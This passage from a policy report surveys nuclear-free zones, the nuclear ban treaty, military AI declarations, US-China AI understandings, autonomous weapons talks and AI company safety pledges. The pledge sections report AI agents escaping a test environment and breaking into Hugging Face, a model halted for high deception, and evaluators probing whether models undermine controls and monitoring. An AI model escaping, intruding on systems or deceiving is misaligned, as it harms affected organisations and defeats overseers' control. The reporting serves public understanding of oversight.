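| Rarotonga, South Pacific (1985) | All five, 1986–1996 | All but the United States |
| Bangkok, Southeast Asia (1995) | None | None |
| Pelindaba, Africa (1996) | All five, 1996 | All but the United States |
| Central Asia (2006) | All five, 2014 | All but the United States |

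Timing cannot explain the result at Bangkok, because the United States, Britain and France signed the protocols for both the South Pacific and Africa within four months of the Bangkok Treaty. A zone does not have to be far from the great powers either, since the Central Asian zone borders Russia and China.

The African case also suggests that a territorial dispute need not prevent a state from signing. The map of the African zone includes Diego Garcia, an island that Britain governed and Mauritius claimed, and which has a large American base. Britain signed but stated that it accepted no obligations for the island. A similar statement about the South China Sea might be possible, but it would exempt much more of the zone.

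Region still matters because it determines how much a clause restricts nuclear-armed states. A rule about exclusive economic zones covers some of the world's busiest naval waters in Southeast Asia but would have no effect in landlocked Central Asia. The wording of the Bangkok protocol was probably the main obstacle to those states signing it, and the same wording would probably have been less of an obstacle elsewhere.

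The South Pacific case complicates the lesson. France had long refused the treaty's protocol banning nuclear tests in the zone, but signed it unchanged in March 1996, two months after its last test there. Waiting can therefore work when an outsider's needs change. The United States signed the same day as France, but thirty years later the Senate has not approved ratification.

### A ban with no side protocol

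The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons contains no separate terms for nuclear powers that want to keep their weapons. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a complete ban. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, along with nearly all the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. The Netherlands attended because its parliament insisted. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the text by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

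The ban covers developing, testing, making, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) sets out. Members may not host another state's weapons or help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and does not allow reservations.

Article 4 of the nuclear ban treaty gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors confirm this. Or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them under a legally binding plan with a fixed timetable. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. A state that hosts another country's weapons has 90 days to have them removed. The order and pace of disarmament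 are flexible, but a nuclear power cannot accept only part of the treaty, such as a promise not to attack its members.

On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban ignored the security problems that made nuclear deterrence necessary. The nuclear powers had little to gain by attending the talks, because the mandate already required a complete ban. The majority could still reply that it is hard to meet the concerns of governments that refuse to attend.

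The final text did suit the outsiders in one respect, because it does not mention the transit of nuclear weapons, which the regional zones left to each member. Article 36 (2014), a British campaign group, had urged that a global ban prohibit transit, and some delegations wanted this in 2017. But members would have struggled to check what passing ships carried, and some worried about navigation rights. The omission did not bring in any of the nuclear powers, for whom transit was a minor problem compared with the duty to disarm.

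This difference in what the treaties demand is the main reason not to compare their results too directly. The Latin American protocol required the nuclear powers to refrain from something they had no plans to do, while the ban requires them to give up more than 12,000 warheads. No interpretive declaration could remove that difference, so the nuclear powers' refusal to join the ban is little evidence of how well it was drafted.

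It is more useful to compare the ban with the same ban plus an optional protocol in which nuclear powers promised not to attack members. The protocol would have added only modest protection, because most of the ban's members already belong to a regional zone. It would mainly have helped a few European members, such as Austria and Ireland, and the eight Southeast Asian members whose regional zone's protocol remains unsigned. Campaigners could also have objected on principle, because accepting such promises from states that keep their arsenals might have looked like accepting the arsenals.

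### Allies as observers

States outside the ban can attend its meetings as observers. They have no vote and none of the treaty's duties, but they pay a share of the costs. NATO members Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands attended the first meeting in Vienna in June 2022, as did Australia. Germany said there that it could not join the treaty because membership would conflict with its NATO duties. Observing is a much weaker step than a partial commitment, since an observer promises nothing about its weapons or alliances. It can still matter politically, because the United States had discouraged its allies from taking part.

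The allies' interest did not last. The Netherlands stayed away in 2023, and Germany and Norway did so in March 2025. Italy, which hosts American nuclear weapons, has declined to attend any meetings, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). By the 2025 meeting, European NATO members were debating whether to accept French nuclear protection or build their own weapons.

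The ban's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The treaty then had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Together they make up just over half the world's states, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Growth has also slowed, with only six parties added since November 2023, when there were 69.

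PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* (2026) describes the most concrete reported result, a voluntary scheme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and charities that can offer money or technical help. Members can run it without the nuclear powers. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that Vietnam proposed recruiting more members through regional dialogue, including with the nuclear-free zones. That might add members, but most states in the zones have already given up nuclear weapons twice, in the NPT and in their regional treaty.

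### The case for stigma

Supporters of the ban reply that they never expected the nuclear powers to join soon. They want to make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier campaigns did with landmines, so that banks stop financing the companies that make them, allies of those powers stop wanting nuclear protection and voters stop accepting the weapons. On this view, a softer treaty would have defeated the purpose by regulating possession instead of banning it.

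The nuclear powers' behavior gives this argument some support. In 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the ban, urging them to withdraw, which it probably would not have done if it thought the treaty was harmless. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes several nuclear powers, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The ban's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier and may have influenced the G20's wording, but Russia's threats over Ukraine are a simpler explanation.

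If the stigma were growing, it should show first among democratic allies with active peace movements, because they would have to give up much less than the nuclear powers. Several of these allies observed meetings of the ban treaty and then stopped attending. Russia's war in Ukraine may have overwhelmed an effect that would have appeared in calmer times. However, the withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that stigma weakens when governments feel threatened, and nuclear weapons matter far more to their owners than landmines do.

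The ban might still be useful if a nuclear power decided to disarm for its own reasons. South Africa, which presided over the review conference, had built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. It dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, and joined the NPT in 1991. South Africa disarmed for reasons other than the NPT, but joining the treaty gave it recognized status as a non-nuclear-weapon state and allowed inspectors to confirm that the weapons were gone.

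## Declarations on military AI and the United States and China

Between 2023 and 2026, governments issued four declarations on how armed forces should use AI. All four are political commitments, so a state that endorses one takes on no legal duty. Governments have so far asked much less of each other on military AI than under the nuclear ban, which a nuclear power could join only by giving up its weapons. Even so, the United States endorsed only three of the declarations and China only one. The two countries have also made promises directly to each other, and the most recent may be only a spoken understanding.

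### What the declarations ask for

Three of the declarations came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. In The Hague in February 2023, governments agreed on a 25-point call to action. Under it, countries should ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI, Courthouse News reported. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. China signed but recommended working through the United Nations, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

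The United States presented its own Political Declaration at the same summit and revised it that November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains each of the declaration's ten measures. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop them. The measures apply to military uses of AI that range from weapons to payroll software. States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. Armed forces should test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

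Endorsers of the Political Declaration also promise to carry out these measures and to publish "appropriate information" about how they do so, though they decide for themselves what is appropriate. The methods and data behind each system should be open to audit, but only by the state's own defense staff. Several measures resemble rules that the Pentagon already had, so the United States was mostly promising to continue what it was doing. The declaration may have meant more change for armies without such rules. By March 2024 it had 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia were not among the early endorsers.

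In Seoul in September 2024, governments endorsed a "blueprint for action", which RSIS (2025) considers a step up from the call to action. Its most notable addition was a clause on keeping "human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). China did not endorse the blueprint.

The February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, focused more on applying the principles. REAIM (2026) recommends that governments keep audit trails, report incidents, review the legality of new weapons and train operators before a system enters service. It also suggests that they appoint a chief responsible AI officer, arrange visits to each other's facilities and set up crisis communications. But many items only invite states to "consider", "encourage" or "promote" something, and the text omits the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons.

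| Declaration | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 states, or about 60 by other counts | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Yes, as its author | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 of the 96 states present | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present, and 45 states by July | No | No |

### Why fewer governments signed at A Coruña

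At the A Coruña summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending (41%) signed the declaration on military AI on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The share had been 64% at the Seoul summit, based on figures in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. At The Hague, it had been about three-quarters.

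The fall was smaller than it first looked. By July 2026, the list of states in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, apparently because some governments had needed more time. If all 45 had attended, they would make up 53% of the 85 attending states. The United States and China were still not on the list.

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This may explain some governments' decisions, but it explains the American one poorly. The United States had already written a declaration that called for legal reviews, testing, training and senior oversight, often in firmer language than the Spanish text. The loss of the nuclear clause would also have made the text somewhat easier to accept for a government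 that objected to detail.

The change of government in Washington explains the American decision better. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of a Swedish peace research institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) compare votes at the UN General Assembly. The United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, under President Biden, and opposed the next one in December 2025, under President Trump. They think the new administration was probably one reason for the switch. On the same day, the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI whose main practical step was three days of informal talks. By opposing talks, it was objecting to the process itself, regardless of the level of detail.

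China had already declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint while Biden was in office, so American politics cannot explain its refusal. Nor can it directly explain why so many other governments held back. They were still interested in the subject, since 167 states had voted for the military AI resolution two months before A Coruña, and 66 had joined the Netherlands and South Korea in sponsoring it. Some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

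Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, offered another reason, saying that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and the fear of holding back while their adversaries did not. Suppose two rival armies each score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each gives 4 to pressing ahead while its rival holds back, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to a race without limits, and 1 to holding back while its rival presses ahead. Whatever its rival does, each army scores higher by pressing ahead (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

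A promise creates this dilemma only if keeping it puts an army at a disadvantage. Testing a weapon and training its operators mostly help the army that does so, although both take time, and a government might worry that voluntary principles will later become law. Governments faced the same dilemma in 2023 and 2024, when more of them signed, so it could explain the fall in signatories only if it had since become worse. The rapid Russian and Chinese progress that Brekelmans described may have made it worse.

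The list of endorsers gives this explanation mixed support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had sponsored the UN resolution but were not on Spain's list in July. All four had also just given up the ban on landmines because they feared Russia. But they depend heavily on American protection and may have been reluctant to sign something Washington had rejected. Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, did sign, and so did Ukraine, which has the most urgent reason to avoid restricting itself.

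### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

As of September 2024, China had not agreed to keep nuclear decisions under human control, according to GZERO Media (2024). Two months later Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments stated in their summaries of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been US policy since 2022, so the new commitment was mainly China's. China had accepted in a bilateral meeting much the same rule that it had declined to endorse at the Seoul summit of about a hundred countries. Its objection at Seoul was probably to something else, such as the forum or the rest of the text.

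The Lima wording is also narrower than the Seoul clause. Under the Lima wording, a system could detect incoming missiles, estimate where they will land and recommend a nuclear reply within two minutes. If a president then approved the recommendation, a human would have made the decision to use the weapons, and both governments would have kept their word. The Seoul clause covers "all actions" concerning nuclear use, which could include the detection and the advice. Outsiders can check whether either government's published doctrine contradicts the promise, but they cannot see how much a leader would rely on the software in a crisis.

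Neither government has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise may have required both to give up very little. It could still be useful if it makes each less afraid that the other has automated its response, because that fear gives each a reason to automate its own.

Trump and Xi added two practical arrangements in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries would also open a communication channel for AI incidents.

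The two governments' accounts differed even in terminology. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is minor, but it shows how quickly accounts can diverge when each side publishes its own.

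More seriously, nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network would seem to qualify, but a drone that fires on the wrong ship because of a software fault might not. Without a definition, a government that wants to stay silent can decide that its own accident does not qualify.

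Outsiders can at least check whether officials hold the meetings, and each government will know whether the other responds when contacted through the channel. The arrangement was never meant to limit what either side builds. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The most ambitious promise is the hardest to pin down. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives his words, in which he described the agreement in several ways:

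- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions set different rules. Suppose a commander orders an offensive and then releases 500 drones that choose their own targets for a week. The operation satisfies the last version because a human launched it. It breaks the first version unless somebody is involved in each drone's decisions. Under the middle version, the answer depends on whether the drones' attacks count as "major", which Bessent did not define. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

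VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so there is no agreed text to settle the question. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin did issue a joint declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

An unwritten promise can bind a state, as France's statements on nuclear testing did in 1974. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties but leaves open whether spoken agreements have legal force. However, Bessent, a finance minister, was describing in a television interview what two presidents had said in private. That is much weaker evidence of an intention to be bound than a president's own public words, and Bessent could not commit China. It is safest to treat the understanding as a political commitment with uncertain terms, like China's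 1988 assurance about "intermediate-range" missiles.

Compliance with even a clear text would be difficult to verify. A software setting that satellites cannot detect can determine whether a drone attacks by itself or waits for a human to approve each strike. Investigators might learn what happened from the system's records after an attack, but those records would belong to the army that carried it out. The A Coruña text calls on governments to keep such records, but neither the United States nor China has endorsed it.

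Bessent's statement that the agreement had nothing to do with the race between the two countries is hard to accept for the military part of that race, because speed is one of the main reasons to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The United States is moving in the same direction. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Both programs are compatible with a rule that a human must be "involved" somewhere.

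### A ban without the leading military powers

Many governments want binding rules that go further than these promises, mainly for autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus and restricted landmines but did not ban them outright.

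A group of government experts has spent three years on a draft. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-level structure, in which states would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war and restrict the rest. In 2025 most governments accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", although India and Israel had reservations. The United States called such control useful guidance but denied that existing law required it.

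States disagree about definitions as much as about principles. The United States, China, Russia and Israel want the rules to cover only "lethal" systems, while most states fear that this would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore want to exclude existing guided missiles, so they would count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies targets as well as selecting and attacking them.

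The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do with the draft. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that a binding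 instrument was still possible.

Campaigners have long proposed leaving the consensus forum, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1996. When the previous review conference failed in 2021, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, accused the United States and Russia of holding the majority "hostage". UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, compared the situation to the one that led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A willing government could invite others to a conference, use the experts' draft as a starting point and adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. Supporters could also work through the General Assembly, where the 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6.

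A coalition could draw on the more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign says the group includes countries with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, so a treaty would restrict at least some armies that might otherwise buy them. Without a veto, the majority could also drop the word "lethal". But some of these states may be willing to negotiate only inside the convention. Bruun and colleagues found that most governments still preferred the convention, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028.

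The obvious objection is that the states that matter most would stay outside. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution, and China abstained. Some of their armies are among the most advanced in military AI. The landmine ban supports the objection, because the powers outside it generally gave up mines only when they did not need them.

The prospects for restricting autonomous weapons are worse than they were for landmines in two respects. Armies were already losing interest in landmines when the ban was negotiated, but they are now buying more autonomous systems. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has a large advantage. Mines also leave physical evidence that researchers can photograph and trace, while investigators of a drone strike may find only wreckage that looks the same whether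 a pilot or a computer chose the target.

How much the objection matters depends on which harm a treaty is meant to prevent. Civilian deaths add up across wars, so a ban that restrains 70 armies could save lives even if the largest armies ignore it, and it might also shrink the market for these weapons. But the danger that automated American and Chinese forces might escalate a clash before anyone can stop it depends almost entirely on those two countries. A treaty without them would do very little to reduce it, and even their vague understanding at Shenzhen could do more.

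A coalition could try to address both dangers by copying the Latin American nuclear-free zone. Its members would accept the full ban, and they would ask the major powers to sign a separate protocol promising only that a human must authorize any major military operation. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi have already agreed to roughly that. The protocol would give each government a written text to accept or refuse, and its negotiators would have to define "major" and "involved". Campaigners might object that the protocol would appear to permit everything below the threshold. The American government, which opposed even informal UN talks on military AI, might well refuse to sign it.

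## Voluntary safety pledges by AI companies

Companies cannot join treaties between states, so a treaty on AI could bind developers only by obliging governments to regulate them. If a company's home state did not join, or joined but passed no law, the company could carry on as before. Since 2023, governments have therefore asked AI developers directly for promises, much as Geneva Call does with armed groups.

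A government has far more power over a company than over a rebel army. Congress could pass an AI safety law if it had the votes, so the realistic alternative to a company's pledge may be regulation rather than no commitment. Companies therefore have a reason to sign even a promise they think is pointless, if signing makes a law look unnecessary.

### The pledges and who made them

In July 2023 seven American developers made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it without safeguards. The July 2023 version covered only models more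 powerful than any yet released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had no obligations under it. In September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made further commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check whether a company had published one. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, though xAI's was a draft.

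President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. That July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each company pledged to monitor what its models can do and make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each also pledged to have an internal team check that these controls work, an independent outside evaluator assess them, and an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

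Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, and the National Law Review points out that it names no agency to supervise the companies. It also sets no standards for who may serve as an evaluator and does not require anyone to publish the findings.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | 16, later 20, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
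| Main duties | Test models, protect weights, share information on risks, label AI-made sound and images | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks exceed its limits | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator, board oversight |
| Checking | Companies' own public reports | Companies' own public reports | An evaluator that each company chooses |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None |
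| Penalties | None | None | None |
| Developers outside | xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers | Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others | Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Mistral and all Chinese developers |

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the 2026 White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the two earlier sets of commitments.

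Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, but other Chinese developers have made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers try to make their models misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of advanced systems. Much of this matches the Western pledges. The main omission is the central Seoul promise to set a limit on risk and stop if a model exceeds it. The Chinese commitments were written for China's industry, and Western developers are not signatories.

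### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

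The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed a year after the first group. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the gap arose because the commitments better suited the first group's existing business.

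Companies scored highest, at 92%, on the commitment to mark AI-made sound and images so that people can tell where they came from. But half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no evidence that they had kept this promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

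These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company can score zero for excellent security that it keeps secret, or earn a point for weak security that it describes well. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly.

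The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing signatories' conduct with their own past conduct and with that of non-signatories, as with armed groups. Wang and colleagues recommend that, a few months after making a pledge, companies report what they have done differently because of it.

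### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it revised the pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may achieve little, because its rivals would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the developer would lose money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. But companies are most tempted to skip safety work when the race is close, so the new condition removes the promise when it would matter most.

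The length of such a pause would depend on the developer's lead. Suppose a "significant" lead is six months and the leading developer is nine months ahead. If it pauses while its rivals continue, its lead shrinks by a month every month, so it may resume after three months. If it is only three months ahead, it need not pause at all. Even if every developer adopted the same policy, at most one could have a significant lead at any time, and in a close race none would.

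An AI company could promise to pause if the other leading developers also did, much as Russia promises not to test nuclear weapons while the United States abstains. Each developer's restraint would then give the others a reason to hold back. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run inside a data center is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

Anthropic's new policy is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitments, which made no exception for companies without a lead over their rivals. Anthropic could reply that each signatory decides for itself what risk is intolerable and that a model's risk depends partly on what rivals are releasing, but no one has the authority to judge whether that is right.

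Companies sometimes stop work on a model for their own reasons. Sanger (2026), a journalist who compared the accord with the 2023 pledges, reports that OpenAI ended work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it showed high levels of deception. A company has commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceives its users, especially after a public scandal. Those reasons are weaker when a model works well for customers but creates risks for everyone else, so a promise to pause is more useful then.

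### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced AI and committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

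Outside testers had usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while a company is still training it or using it internally. The danger also depends on company procedures that testers cannot judge from the finished model, such as whether monitoring covers every system and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo was a nonprofit when many of its arguments first circulated and is now a candidate to do embedded evaluation. It therefore has an interest in this conclusion, although the Hugging Face case supports it.

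Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted information.

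Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI announced its program on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. It chose four organizations:

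- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
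- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Evaluators have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

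The rules also limit what Apollo can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find it in the records, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

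Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. He thinks it plausibly meets the White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Altman's promise was specific enough for critics to compare with the result, whereas almost any outside review would satisfy the accord.

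In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be less willing to speak frankly to an evaluator, even one the company has invited.

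Sanger traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. India could decide which reactors to put under safeguards, but the IAEA employed the inspectors and set their methods. The AI companies choose both what outsiders may examine and who examines it. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which should help it compare them, but much of the outside scrutiny therefore depends on one small organization keeping both companies' goodwill.

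### How a pledge can acquire force

A company that makes a voluntary pledge in public can face legal consequences if it misleads people about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The agency does not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone. It also does not have to show that the company meant to bind itself, although the judges in the French nuclear testing case did require such intent.

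The US Federal Trade Commission has often used its power to police deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the settlement. AI safety pledges are harder to enforce this way. A promise to have "robust" controls is difficult to prove false, and a court might doubt that people choose a chatbot because of how its maker protects model weights. A precise claim, such as that an outside evaluator tested a certain model before release, would be much easier to challenge.

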